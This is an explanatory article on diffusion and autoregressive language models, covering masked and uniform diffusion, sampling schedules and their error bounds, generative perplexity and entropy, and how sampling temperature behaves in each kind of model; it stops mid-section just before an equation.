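# Diffusion and autoregressive language models: sampling temperature, the quality-diversity trade-off, and the evidence on generated text

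## Writing left to right and writing by filling in blanks

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and draws from those probabilities to produce new text. Nearly all the well-known ones are autoregressive, which means they write from left to right, one small piece at a time, with each piece depending on everything before it. Diffusion language models instead start with a text made entirely of blanks or random words, and fill in or replace many positions at once over several rounds.

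Both procedures involve chance at each step, and both have settings that control how much. Temperature is the most familiar setting. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely words, which usually makes the text smoother and less varied. Any comparison of the two kinds of model therefore depends on how each one turns probabilities into text.

### Tokens, scores and probabilities

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a baseline in small experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Google's diffusion model DiffusionGemma has a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026).

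For each position it has to predict, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

A model with a vocabulary of only three tokens might continue "The ferry left before" by giving "dawn" a score of 2, "noon" a score of 1 and "breakfast" a score of 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Only the differences between scores matter, so a token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely, whatever the other tokens score.

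### Left to right

An autoregressive model uses the chain rule of probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the text. The formula is exact, since any probability distribution over texts factorises this way. During training, the network is shown real text and adjusted to give each actual next token a higher probability. Dieleman (2026) explains in *Continuous diffusion language models* that this factorisation is appealing because it splits one hard task into many easier ones, all instances of the same problem, so one network can serve for every position.

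Suppose each word of "The ferry left before dawn" is one token, and the model gives the five words, in order, the probabilities 0.1, 0.002, 0.05, 0.04 and 0.2. The probability of the whole sentence is their product, 0.00000008, or 8 in 100 million. To write the sentence, the model draws "The" from its first set of probabilities, runs again with "The" as input, draws "ferry", and so on. Five tokens take five runs of the network, and later runs can't change a token that has already been drawn.

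### Filling in blanks

Masked diffusion starts with a process that replaces the words of a sentence, one after another, with a special mask token until only masks remain (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Simplified and Generalized Masked Diffusion for Discrete Data*). At each time $t$ between 0 and 1, a token is unchanged with probability $\alpha_t$ and masked with probability $1-\alpha_t$, independently of the others. Under the common schedule $\alpha_t = 1 - t$, about 40 per cent of the tokens are masked at $t = 0.4$.

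*Masked Diffusion Models Are Secretly Time-Agnostic Masked Models* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that training doesn't need a time variable, because the number of masks is enough. Each training step draws a random number $n$ between 1 and $L$, masks $n$ random positions of a real text, and has the network predict the missing tokens. With $n = 2$, "The ferry left before dawn" might become "The □ left before □", where □ stands for a mask. The network, called the denoiser, outputs a probability for every possible token at each gap. If it gives "ferry" 0.03 and "dawn" 0.2, the penalty is the average of $-\ln 0.03$ and $-\ln 0.2$, about 2.56, and training adjusts the network to reduce it. Tokens that stayed visible add nothing to the penalty.

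Averaging this penalty over random choices of positions, and then adding up the averages for every $n$, gives a quantity with a useful guarantee:

$$-\log p(x) \;\le\; \sum_{n=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l\ \text{masked}} -\log p_\theta(x^l \mid x_n)\right]$$

In this formula, $x_n$ is the text with $n$ masks in it and $p_\theta$ is the network's prediction. The left side measures how improbable the whole text is under the model. The right side is never smaller than the left, so lowering it on real text is a principled way to train the network. *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2024) points out that this objective is a weighted average of the fill-in-the-blank losses used to train BERT, Google's 2018 model for understanding text.

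To generate text, the model starts with a sequence made entirely of masks. In each round, the denoiser makes a prediction for every mask, and the sampler (the procedure that turns predictions into text) draws tokens for some of them. The rest stay masked until a later round. The table shows both procedures generating the ferry sentence; the diffusion column shows one of many possible runs.

| Round | Autoregressive model | Masked diffusion model |
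|---|---|---|
| Start | (nothing) | □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | The | □ □ left □ □ |
| 2 | The ferry | The □ left □ dawn |
| 3 | The ferry left | The ferry left before dawn |
| 4 | The ferry left before | |
| 5 | The ferry left before dawn | |

In the third round the diffusion model has text on both sides of each gap, which an autoregressive model never has. It also finishes two rounds early, but tokens filled in the same round cannot depend on one another. Suppose the text so far is "The ferry left □ □", and "before dawn" and "on time" are equally likely endings. The denoiser predicts each gap separately, giving "before" and "on" 50 per cent each, and "dawn" and "time" 50 per cent each. If the sampler fills both gaps at once, half of all draws come out as "on dawn" or "before time". Filling one gap and running the network again before filling the other avoids the problem but requires an extra run.

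Another disadvantage of masked diffusion models is that the exact probability of a text is harder to compute. An autoregressive model gives this probability by multiplying $L$ numbers. A masked diffusion model can reach the same text by many routes. Even if it fills one gap at a time, it can fill in five tokens in 120 different orders. The text's probability is the sum over all routes, and *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (Franca and Tong, 2026) explains that this sum is infeasible to compute for texts of realistic length. The formula above gives only a bound on the probability.

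An autoregressive model can be seen as a diffusion model that unmasks tokens in a fixed order. *Structured Denoising Diffusion Models in Discrete State-Spaces* (Austin, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) considers a noise process that masks a text one token per step, strictly from right to left. Reversing this process restores the tokens from left to right, and the training loss becomes the ordinary autoregressive one.

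### Random words, and text in blocks

Masking is not the only way to destroy a text. In uniform diffusion the noise swaps tokens for random ones from the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the chance of finding token $v$ at a given position at time $t$ is

$$P_t(v) = \begin{cases} \kappa_t + \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is the original token} \\[1ex] \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V} & \text{if } v \text{ is any other token} \end{cases}$$

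where $\kappa_t$, the chance that the noise has left the position alone, falls from 1 to 0 as time runs on. The original token has the extra $1/V$ share because a random draw can land on it by luck. Generation begins with random words. The *DiffusionGemma* report illustrates this with a text of two tokens that starts as "blue moon", passes through "dark cloud" and ends as "red sunset".

A mask marks where a token is missing. When the noise consists of random words instead, the denoiser also has to work out which tokens are noise, but it can keep revising every token. Under plain masking, a restored token is final. The survey *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) gives this limitation as the main reason some researchers mix the two kinds of noise.

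Block diffusion combines diffusion with left-to-right writing. The model produces a block of text by diffusion, freezes it, adds it to the context and starts on the next block. Unlike the basic method, it doesn't need to fix the length of the text before it starts. With blocks of one token the procedure is autoregressive, and with a single block as long as the text it is ordinary diffusion. DiffusionGemma uses blocks of 256 tokens, with uniform diffusion inside each.

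### From D3PM to DiffusionGemma

Discrete diffusion for text began in 2021 with three methods: multinomial diffusion (which used uniform noise), SUNDAE, and the D3PM framework of Austin and colleagues at Google. D3PM describes noise with a table of the chances that each token turns into each other token, so masking and uniform noise are two choices of table. According to the survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026), nearly all later formulations are special cases, continuous-time limits or rewritings of D3PM. In 2022 the field turned to methods such as Diffusion-LM that represent tokens as vectors and add continuous noise, as image generators do. After 2023 almost all new work was discrete again. Dieleman, who had worked on two of the continuous methods, suspects that the arrival of ChatGPT shifted attention from elegance to raw performance, though he calls this speculative.

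*Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution* (Lou, Meng and Ermon, 2023) began the revival of discrete diffusion with SEDD, which has a uniform and a masked version. Its network estimates how much more or less likely a text would become if one of its tokens changed. In 2024, Sahoo and colleagues, with MDLM, and Shi and colleagues, with MD4, concurrently reduced masked diffusion to the weighted fill-in-the-blank loss. Zheng and colleagues then proved that the masked version of SEDD is equivalent to this masked diffusion model.

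In 2025, LLaDA and Dream scaled masked diffusion to seven or eight billion parameters, the size of a small modern chatbot. Several groups published block diffusion methods the same year; Google DeepMind's team traces its own version to an unpublished manuscript of June 2023. By 2025 companies had also built diffusion language models, including Mercury from the start-up Inception Labs, Gemini Diffusion from Google DeepMind, and Seed Diffusion. Mercury 2 was out by February 2026, when *Diffusion Language Models* (Pynadath and Zhang, 2026) mentioned it as a recent development that had increased interest in the field. Google announced DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026 (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026, *DiffusionGemma*). Its developers converted it from Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, rather than training it from scratch, and it can still write left to right. Continuous methods have also begun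 to come back.

### Two scores for a generated text

Researchers have long judged autoregressive models by perplexity on human-written text that the model did not train on. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise per token, where surprise means the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token. Since diffusion models offer only a bound on that quantity, and the bound is looser for some designs than for others, the field turned the test around. In generative perplexity the model under test writes the texts, and a separate autoregressive model, usually GPT-2 Large, supplies the probabilities. For $N$ texts of $n$ tokens each, *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026) defines it as

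$$\text{Gen-PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{Nn}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p_{\text{eval}}\left(x^{(i),j}\mid x^{(i),<j}\right)\right)$$

where $p_{\text{eval}}$ is the scorer's probability for token $j$ of text $i$, given the tokens before it. If the scorer gave the ferry sentence the same five probabilities as above, the product would again be 0.00000008, and the perplexity would be the fifth root of its inverse, about 26. On average, then, each word is as surprising as a blind draw from 26 equally likely tokens. Lower means more predictable to the scorer. It tells nothing directly about how well the generating model fits human text, a distinction that *Open CDLM* (2026) stresses.

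Papers average perplexity in different ways. *Diffusion Language Models as Open Quantum Systems* (2026) computes a perplexity for each text and takes the mean, while the formula above pools the surprise across texts before computing perplexity. Two texts of equal length with perplexities of 10 and 40 average 25 by the first method and 20 by the second, so figures from different papers may not be directly comparable.

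Token entropy measures how evenly a text spreads over different tokens. If token $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the text, then

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

and researchers average this over texts. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural; a few papers use base 2 and report bits, which gives figures about 1.44 times larger. The four-token text "lane lane lane right" has shares of 0.75 and 0.25 and an entropy of 0.56 nats. Four different tokens would score $\ln 4$, about 1.39, and the same token four times would score zero.

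The entropy of a 1,024-token text cannot exceed 6.93 nats, and the entropy of the 128-token windows that *Learning from Context* (2026) uses cannot exceed 4.85 nats, so a low figure may only reflect a short sample.

Neither perplexity nor entropy measures good writing. Repetition is the easiest way to lower perplexity, because once a phrase has appeared several times, the scoring model gives it a high probability of appearing again. Zheng and colleagues print a passage from a masked diffusion model that runs "From lane lane lane lane lane lane lane on the right lane". Every word in such a passage after the first few is easy to predict, but the writing is bad. Conversely, if 1,024 tokens are drawn uniformly at random from GPT-2's vocabulary, hardly any will repeat, so the entropy is close to its maximum, but the text is gibberish and its perplexity is enormous.

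Human writing lies between these extremes. It uses a few common words such as "the" and "of" very often, which lowers its entropy, but it is not fully predictable from the preceding words, which raises its perplexity. Franca and Tong measured a generative perplexity of 17.1 and a token entropy of 5.48 nats for a sample of ordinary web text. A program that repeated one phrase could get a lower perplexity, and one that picked words at random could get a higher entropy, so many papers now plot the two scores against each other. However, Franca and Tong also showed that a fixed list of common words can do well on both.

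## How a masked diffusion model draws a text

Ancestral sampling, the basic way of generating text with a masked diffusion model, runs the masking process backwards, from time 1 to time 0. At each step the sampler decides whether to fill each masked position now, and if so with which token. The network affects only the choice of token.

### The reverse step

Suppose the sampler has reached time $t$ and moves to an earlier time $s$. The masking process never removes a mask, so every position with a mask at $s$ also has one at $t$. The chance of a mask is $1-\alpha_s$ at time $s$ and $1-\alpha_t$ at time $t$. A position with a mask at $t$ therefore already had one at $s$ with probability $(1-\alpha_s)/(1-\alpha_t)$. The reverse step keeps the mask with this probability, and otherwise draws a token from the denoiser. For a masked position $l$, the step that Zheng and colleagues write down is

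$$p(x_s^l = v \mid x_t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1-\alpha_s}{1-\alpha_t} & \text{if } v \text{ is the mask} \\[1.5ex] \dfrac{\alpha_s-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\; p_\theta(v \mid x_t) & \text{if } v \text{ is an ordinary token} \end{cases}$$

where $x_t$ is the whole partly masked text and $p_\theta$ is the denoiser's prediction for position $l$. A position that already holds a token keeps it with certainty. In the basic sampler, then, an early mistake stays in the text, and later tokens have to fit around it.

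Under the common schedule $\alpha_t = 1-t$, a masked position stays masked in a step from time $t$ to time $s$ with probability $s/t$. With four equal steps, the sampler fills a masked position with probability 25 per cent in the first step, 33 in the second, 50 in the third and 100 in the last. Fewer masks remain on average at each step, so each position has the same overall chance, 25 per cent, of getting its token in any given step. For a five-token sentence, that means an average of 1.25 tokens per step, but the number varies, and in 24 per cent of runs the first step fills nothing.

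### One token at a time, in random order

The probability of filling a position depends only on $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_t$. It doesn't depend on the denoiser's output, on the words already in place or on where the position is, so every remaining mask is equally likely to go next. Zheng and colleagues built their first-hitting sampler on this observation. Instead of taking many small steps and checking after each one whether anything has changed, it computes when the next change will happen. If $n$ masks remain at time $\tau_n$, the sampler fills the next one at time

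$$\tau_{n-1} = \alpha^{-1}\!\left(1 - u^{1/n}\,(1-\alpha_{\tau_n})\right)$$

where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 and $\alpha^{-1}$ converts a value of $\alpha$ back into a time. Under the common schedule this reduces to $\tau_{n-1} = \tau_n u^{1/n}$, which is easy to derive. Each mask lasts until an earlier time $s$ with probability $s/\tau_n$, so all $n$ of them last that long with probability $(s/\tau_n)^n$. Setting this equal to $u$ and solving for $s$ gives the formula. With five masks at time 1 and $u = 0.5$, the first token arrives at time 0.87. The sampler then picks one of the masks at random, runs the network and draws the token.

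This produces each text with the same probability as ancestral sampling with infinitely many steps. Since the denoiser doesn't need the time as an input, the sampler doesn't have to track it. It can fill a random blank, run the network again, and repeat until no blanks are left.

The new sampler also needs much less computation. Researchers had been running ancestral sampling with thousands of steps for texts of 1,024 tokens, although at most 1,024 of those steps can change the text. Caching the network's last output avoids rerunning the network when the text hasn't changed, but the original code still drew random numbers for every masked position and every vocabulary word at each step. The first-hitting sampler draws one token per step. In Zheng and colleagues' tests it was up to 20 times faster, though the gain depends on the hardware and the settings.

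Sampling one token at a time is also exact, meaning that the sampler adds no error of its own. The chain rule of probability holds for any order of the tokens, so a perfect denoiser would reproduce the distribution of the training text. But a text of $L$ tokens takes $L$ runs of the network, as many as an autoregressive model needs. Each run takes more computation, because an autoregressive model can store its computations for earlier tokens and process only the newest one, whereas a standard masked model reprocesses the whole sequence (Feng, Geng and colleagues, 2025, *Theoretical Benefit and Limitation of Diffusion Language Model*). Masked diffusion can be faster only if it fills several positions per run.

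### What goes wrong when tokens share a step

Tokens drawn in the same step can combine halves of two different phrases, as in the ferry example. How often this happens depends on the number of steps.

For example, a two-word gap might read "New York" in half of the training texts and "Los Angeles" in the other half. With both words masked, a perfect denoiser gives "New" and "Los" a probability of 50 per cent each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" 50 per cent each in the second. The table shows the percentage of runs that produce each pair.

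| How the sampler fills the gap | New York | Los Angeles | New Angeles | Los York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words in one step | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Two ancestral steps, each word assigned to a step at random | 37.5 | 37.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| One word per step | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

As with the ferry endings, half the outputs are wrong when both words are drawn in the same step, and none otherwise. Ancestral sampling with two steps draws both words in the same step half of the time, so a quarter of its outputs are wrong. With $N$ equal steps, the words share a step with probability $1/N$ and the fraction of wrong outputs is $1/(2N)$, which is 5 per cent with 10 steps and 0.5 per cent with 100.

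Trained networks show the same failure. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "San York", a mixture of "San Diego" and "New York". The same network produced valid city names when it filled in one token at a time.

Total correlation measures how much dependence is lost. It is the sum of the entropies of the separate tokens minus their joint entropy. In the city example, each word has one bit of entropy and the pair also has one bit, so the total correlation is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit. Tokens that are independent given the visible text have a total correlation of zero, so the sampler can fill them together without losing any dependence.

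Lavenant and Zanella (2025), in *Error Bounds and Optimal Schedules for Masked Diffusions with Factorized Approximations*, use this to bound a sampler's error by the sum of two parts, one from imperfect predictions and one from treating tokens as independent. The second part is zero at one token per step. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, turn the bound into an exact equation for ancestral sampling:

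$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{data} \,\|\, \text{output}) = B + C - R$$

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much more surprising real text is, on average, under the sampler's distribution than under the data distribution. $B$ is the expected total correlation among tokens that share a step, and $C$ is the error from imperfect predictions. $R$ reduces the divergence because the sampler groups the positions at random each time, and the average of the distributions from different groupings is closer to the data than those distributions are on average. In the city example with two steps and a perfect denoiser, $B$ is 0.5 bits, $C$ is zero and $R$ is about 0.085 bits, so the divergence is about 0.415 bits.

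Only $B$ comes directly from filling tokens together. For a fixed kind of text and $N$ equal steps, it approaches

$$B \approx \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i} I(X_i; X_{-i})$$

as $N$ grows, where $I(X_i; X_{-i})$ is the mutual information between token $i$ and the rest of the text, meaning how many bits the rest reveals about that token. Doubling the number of steps therefore roughly halves the loss. Each city word reveals the other completely, so the sum is 2 bits and the loss is $1/N$.

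The loss remains even when there are as many steps as tokens, because some steps still fill several tokens at once. Amin and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 equal steps for a text of 1,024 tokens, 63 per cent of the tokens share a step with at least one other. About 377 steps fill nothing, another 377 fill exactly one token, and the remaining 270 or so fill the other 647 tokens. Most of this sharing is harmless, since two tokens far apart in a text often have little to do with each other, and on average only about 512 of the 523,776 possible pairs share a step. The mismatched draws make the output slightly too random, which a lower temperature can partly offset.

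### How many steps are enough

The answer depends first on what counts as an error, and Feng and colleagues compare two measures. Token error rate is the perplexity of real text under the generator, so it averages over tokens. Sequence error rate is the probability that the generator produces a text that is impossible in the target language, so a single bad token makes the whole text count as an error.

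They prove that for n-gram languages, in which each token depends only on the few before it, the number of steps needed for a near-optimal token error rate doesn't grow with the length of the text. They also construct a language with 16 tokens where the number of steps needed for a near-optimal sequence error rate does grow with length. In that language, for some constant $C$, a sampler that takes $CL$ steps to write $L$ tokens gets more than half of its texts wrong, even with a nearly perfect denoiser.

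A list of unrelated city names shows how both results can hold. With $N$ steps, each name is wrong with probability $1/(2N)$, so the average error per name depends only on $N$. The chance that all $m$ names on a list are right is $(1-1/(2N))^m$, which shrinks as the list grows. To get the whole list right half the time, a sampler needs about 72 steps for 100 names and about 720 for 1,000.

Feng and colleagues also trained masked and autoregressive models of the same size on strings from artificial languages. With about 64 steps, the masked models matched the autoregressive ones in generative perplexity and were 1.57 times as fast. The share of invalid strings fell much more slowly with more steps and was still above zero at 2,048, while the autoregressive models produced none.

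They tested a masked model with 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, where its answers averaged about 30 tokens. Its accuracy dropped sharply when it used fewer steps than there were tokens in the answer. They also report that a masked model matched GPT-2 Medium's generative perplexity on web text in 32 steps. This evidence is weaker because rounding errors in samplers of that period could lower the perplexity of masked models.

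The number of steps also depends on how the tokens of a text depend on one another. Li and Cai (2025), in *A Convergence Theory for Diffusion Language Models*, prove that with $T$ steps of roughly equal size, the sampling error is at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_i I(X_i; X_{-i})$$

plus the error from imperfect training. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no better guarantee of this kind is possible for all texts at once. For particular kinds of text, though, a well-chosen schedule can do far better.

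In *Optimal inference schedules for masked diffusion models*, Chen, Cong and Li (2025) derive the exact error of any schedule that fixes in advance how many random positions to fill at each step. The error depends on a curve whose height at $j$ is the average number of bits that $j-1$ randomly chosen tokens reveal about another random token. The curve starts at zero and never falls. Each token is drawn using only the tokens visible when its step began, so the schedule's error is the sum, over all tokens, of how far the curve has risen since the start of that token's step. The best schedule takes small steps where the curve climbs and large steps where it is flat.

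Two artificial kinds of text, each 1,000 tokens long, show how much the schedule matters. In the first, a single coin flip decides every token, so all 1,000 are identical. A sampler can generate this text without error in two steps, filling one token and then the other 999. In the second, every token is a fair coin flip, except that the total number of heads is always even. Any 999 of these tokens are independent, and together they determine the last, so a sampler can also generate this text in two steps, filling 999 tokens and then the last one. Swapping the schedules makes the tokens in the first text random instead of identical and gives the second an odd number of heads half the time.

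A sampler that isn't given the curve can't always find it in a small number of steps. Chen and colleagues prove this using completely random text and text from an unknown code, whose tokens look independent until a certain number of them are visible and then determine all the others. Any single sampler that handles both reliably needs a number of steps that grows in proportion to the length of the text.

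They also offer a practical fallback, a schedule that needs only one number describing the data. The number can be the total correlation of the whole text, or a related quantity called the dual total correlation, which is the entropy of the text minus the entropy each token still has when all the others are known. For a text of $n$ tokens and an allowed error of $\varepsilon$, the number of steps grows roughly as

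$$\log n \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{TC}, \mathrm{DTC})}{\varepsilon}$$

if the user picks the smaller of the two. The identical tokens have a dual total correlation of 1 bit, and the even-heads text has a total correlation of 1 bit, so both need few steps under this rule. In practice users can try several values and look at the output. The schedules already in common use, known as cosine and log-linear, fill few tokens at first and more later. That suits text whose first few tokens settle much of the rest.

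Those schedules do not depend on what the sampler has written so far. In *Serial Depth of Adaptive Parallel Sampling*, Wen, Liang and colleagues (2026) study the minimum number of steps a deterministic rule needs when it can choose its next positions based on the words already in place. With exact predictions and a fixed error tolerance, this minimum ranges from about $\log \log n$ to a number proportional to $n$.

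The low end applies to binary sequences in which each token depends directly only on its neighbours and the dependence fades with distance. A sampler can first fill widely spaced positions, which are nearly independent, and then repeatedly fill the middle of every gap at once. For a sequence of 65,536 tokens, $\log_2 \log_2 n$ is 4, and the proof adds a constant to this. The high end includes random orderings of the numbers 1 to $n$, where every number must differ from all the others. Keeping the error to half a bit then takes about $0.75n$ steps.

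Real text presumably has both fading local dependence and long-range constraints, so neither extreme predicts how it will behave. Wen and colleagues tested the spaced-out schedule on two pretrained masked models and five kinds of text. With five steps, it gave held-out text a higher average log-likelihood than random selection did with eight, and it ran about 1.5 times faster. Log-likelihood measures how well the sampler's distribution covers human text, but does not directly test whether the sampler's output reads better.

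*Diffusion Language Models are Provably Optimal Parallel Samplers* (2025) proves that diffusion language models can reach the smallest possible number of sequential steps if they write intermediate working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. For autoregressive models, the number of steps grows with the number of elementary operations in the computation. The theorem shows what diffusion models can do in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find a model that does it.

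### Uniform diffusion can change its mind

The basic masked sampler can't repair "Los York" once both words are in place. Uniform diffusion can, since every step may replace any token. Sakurai, Pynadath and colleagues (2026), in *Simplex Relaxation for Discrete Diffusion*, give a general reverse step that covers both kinds of model. For uniform noise, a position that holds token $z$ at time $t$ holds token $v$ at the earlier time $s$ with probability

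$$\frac{\left(\rho\,[v=z] + \dfrac{1-\rho}{V}\right)\left(\kappa_s\,\hat p(v) + \dfrac{1-\kappa_s}{V}\right)}{\kappa_t\,\hat p(z) + \dfrac{1-\kappa_t}{V}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\kappa_t}{\kappa_s}$$

where $\hat p$ is the denoiser's prediction of the original token, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $[v=z]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. As before, $\kappa_t$ is the chance that the noise has left a position alone by time $t$. The first bracket is the chance that the noise turned $v$ into $z$ between the two times. The second is the chance of finding $v$ at time $s$ in the first place. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

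Suppose the vocabulary is just the four city words and the text reads "Los York". The sampler moves from $\kappa_t = 0.25$ to $\kappa_s = 0.5$, and the denoiser gives the second position a 90 per cent chance of being "Angeles" and a 10 per cent chance of being "York". The formula keeps "York" with probability 51 per cent, changes it to "Angeles" with probability 34 per cent, and picks each of the other two words with probability 7 per cent. Later steps give the sampler more chances to correct the word. In masked diffusion the noise can only turn a word into a mask, so the same general formula leaves every visible word unchanged.

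Chen and Wang (2026), in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*, find that uniform diffusion can need fewer steps than masked diffusion, for a reason other than its ability to correct itself. They prove that uniform diffusion can match a guarantee already known for masked diffusion, in which the number of steps grows in proportion to the dual total correlation, up to logarithmic factors. On data made of exponentially many random bit strings of length $d$, uniform diffusion needs about $\sqrt{d}$ steps, whereas masked diffusion can need about $d$, again up to logarithmic factors. At $d = 10{,}000$, that is roughly 100 steps against 10,000.

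The difference comes from the width of the range of noise levels at which the network's predictions are informative. A sampler has to run the network near this range to learn which strings the data contain. The range covers a fraction of about $\log d / d$ of all noise levels in masked diffusion and about $\sqrt{\log d / d}$ in uniform diffusion, where it is much wider and so takes fewer runs to find. The proof does not rely on masked diffusion's inability to revise tokens. The result for masked diffusion is also a worst case, since it assumes a network whose small errors hide as much information as possible, so it leaves open whether uniform models of ordinary language need fewer steps than masked ones.

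## What temperature does in each kind of model

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides every token's score before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between scores, and a temperature above 1 narrows them. The table shows the formula applied to the scores from the ferry example, which were 2 for "dawn", 1 for "noon" and 0 for "breakfast".

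| Temperature | dawn | noon | breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 programs simply take the token with the highest score. This is greedy decoding.

Changing the temperature is equivalent to raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to one. Some papers therefore use the inverse temperature, $\lambda = 1/T$. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 hardly affects a token that was half as likely as the most likely token, since it becomes 46 per cent as likely. But a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes about 28,000 times less likely. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of such tokens, and together they can account for a fair number of draws, so even a slightly lower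 temperature removes many odd words.

If an autoregressive model's predictions are exactly right, the correct temperature is 1, because each token is then drawn with its true probability given the earlier ones. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities is the true probability of the whole text. Any other temperature changes the distribution. Real models make mistakes, especially about unlikely tokens, and people lower the temperature to avoid these mistakes or because they prefer more typical text.

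### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole texts

Lowering the temperature seems to make likely texts likelier, but it does so one token at a time, and the result can be quite different from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Scheufele, Blohm and Garg (2026), in *Temperature Scaling in Discrete Sequence (Language) Models*, study this difference. Whole-text temperature applies the power $1/T$ to the probability of the complete text $x$:

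$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{Z_T}, \qquad Z_T = \sum_{x'} p(x')^{1/T}$$

Suppose a model starts a text with A (probability 60 per cent) or B (probability 40 per cent). Ten equally likely endings can follow A, but only one can follow B. The most likely text is B with its ending, at 40 per cent, while each of the ten A texts has a probability of 6 per cent.

At temperature 0.5, both rules square the probabilities. The token-wise rule squares 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.36 and 0.16, so the probability of B falls from 40 per cent to 0.16/0.52, or 31 per cent. The whole-text rule squares 0.06 for each of the ten A texts to get 0.0036, which adds up to 0.036. The B text gets 0.16, so the probability of B rises from 40 per cent to 0.16/0.196, or 82 per cent.

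By the whole-text standard, the token-wise rule goes wrong because it sharpens the first choice regardless of what can follow. The probability of A is spread over ten texts, and squaring shrinks each of those small probabilities by a much larger factor than it shrinks the single large probability of the B text. Below a temperature of about 0.18, the token-wise rule makes the B text less likely than each of the A texts, whereas whole-text sharpening never changes which of two texts is more likely.

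The whole-text rule isn't always better, because preferring it assumes that the model's most probable texts are also the best. If the ten A endings were ten phrasings of the same correct answer, the token-wise rule would be better for a user.

The whole-text rule is also impractical to apply directly. $Z_T$ is a sum over every possible text, and with GPT-2's vocabulary the number of texts of 1,024 tokens has more than 4,800 digits. Scheufele and colleagues instead fine-tune a model so that its probabilities approximate the sharpened ones. They avoid computing $Z_T$ by comparing pairs of texts, because it cancels in the ratio of their probabilities. If the original model makes one text 100 times as likely as another, a model with a whole-text temperature of 0.5 should make it 10,000 times as likely. They fit this relationship over many pairs to get what they call the effective temperature.

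In their measurements, token temperature was a poor guide to effective temperature. At a token temperature of 0.8, the effective temperature was 0.94 for GPT-2 and 0.93 for BD3LM, a block diffusion model. Token temperatures of up to 3 never raised the effective temperature above 1.10 for GPT-2 or 1.04 for BD3LM, whereas the fine-tuned versions reached 2.50 and 2.36. Token-wise sharpening also harmed the models' predictions more than fine-tuning did. At an effective temperature of 0.5, GPT-2's average loss on real web text was 5.50 nats per token with token-wise sharpening and 3.33 with fine-tuning.

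The benefit for practical tasks is less clear. The same group fine-tuned two autoregressive models on maths problems, aiming for a whole-text temperature of 0.25. On a 500-problem maths test, Qwen2.5-7B originally solved 21.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 37.6 per cent with token-wise sharpening and 39.9 per cent after the whole-text method. However, fine-tuning with a target temperature of 1, which involves no sharpening, gave 41.9 per cent, so sharpening can't explain the gain. On the programming test HumanEval, the same model's score rose from 29.6 to 53.9 per cent with token-wise sharpening and to 37.0 per cent with the whole-text method. The other model, Phi-3.5-mini, did better with the whole-text method on both tests.

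### The order of filling in changes what temperature does

At temperature 1, a perfect masked model that fills in one token at a time samples as exactly as an autoregressive model, whatever order it uses. At other temperatures, the order affects the distribution of the generated text.

In the A and B example, suppose the eleven endings are eleven different tokens. The order in which a sampler fills in the tokens then changes how often it picks B, even with the same network and temperature. At temperature 0.5, a sampler that fills in the first token first picks B 31 per cent of the time, as before. A sampler that fills in the ending first chooses among ten endings with a probability of 6 per cent each and one with 40 per cent. It picks B's ending 82 per cent of the time, and the ending determines the first token. Choosing between the two orders at random gives B in 56 per cent of texts.

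A related effect appears in BD3LM, where token-wise sharpening makes the probability of a text depend heavily on the order in which its tokens are filled in. Scheufele and colleagues computed the log-probability of the same text under different fill-in orders. At an effective temperature of 0.5, the variance across orders was 624 with token-wise sharpening and between 72 and 135 for their fine-tuned versions.

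### Why a perfect masked model needs a temperature other than 1

Masked diffusion loses some of the dependence between tokens sampled in the same step, as in the "New Angeles" example, so its output is too random. Amin and colleagues prove that changing the temperature can partly compensate for this loss, even when the denoiser makes no errors.

Their equation for the sampling error, introduced in the previous section, becomes at inverse temperature $\lambda$

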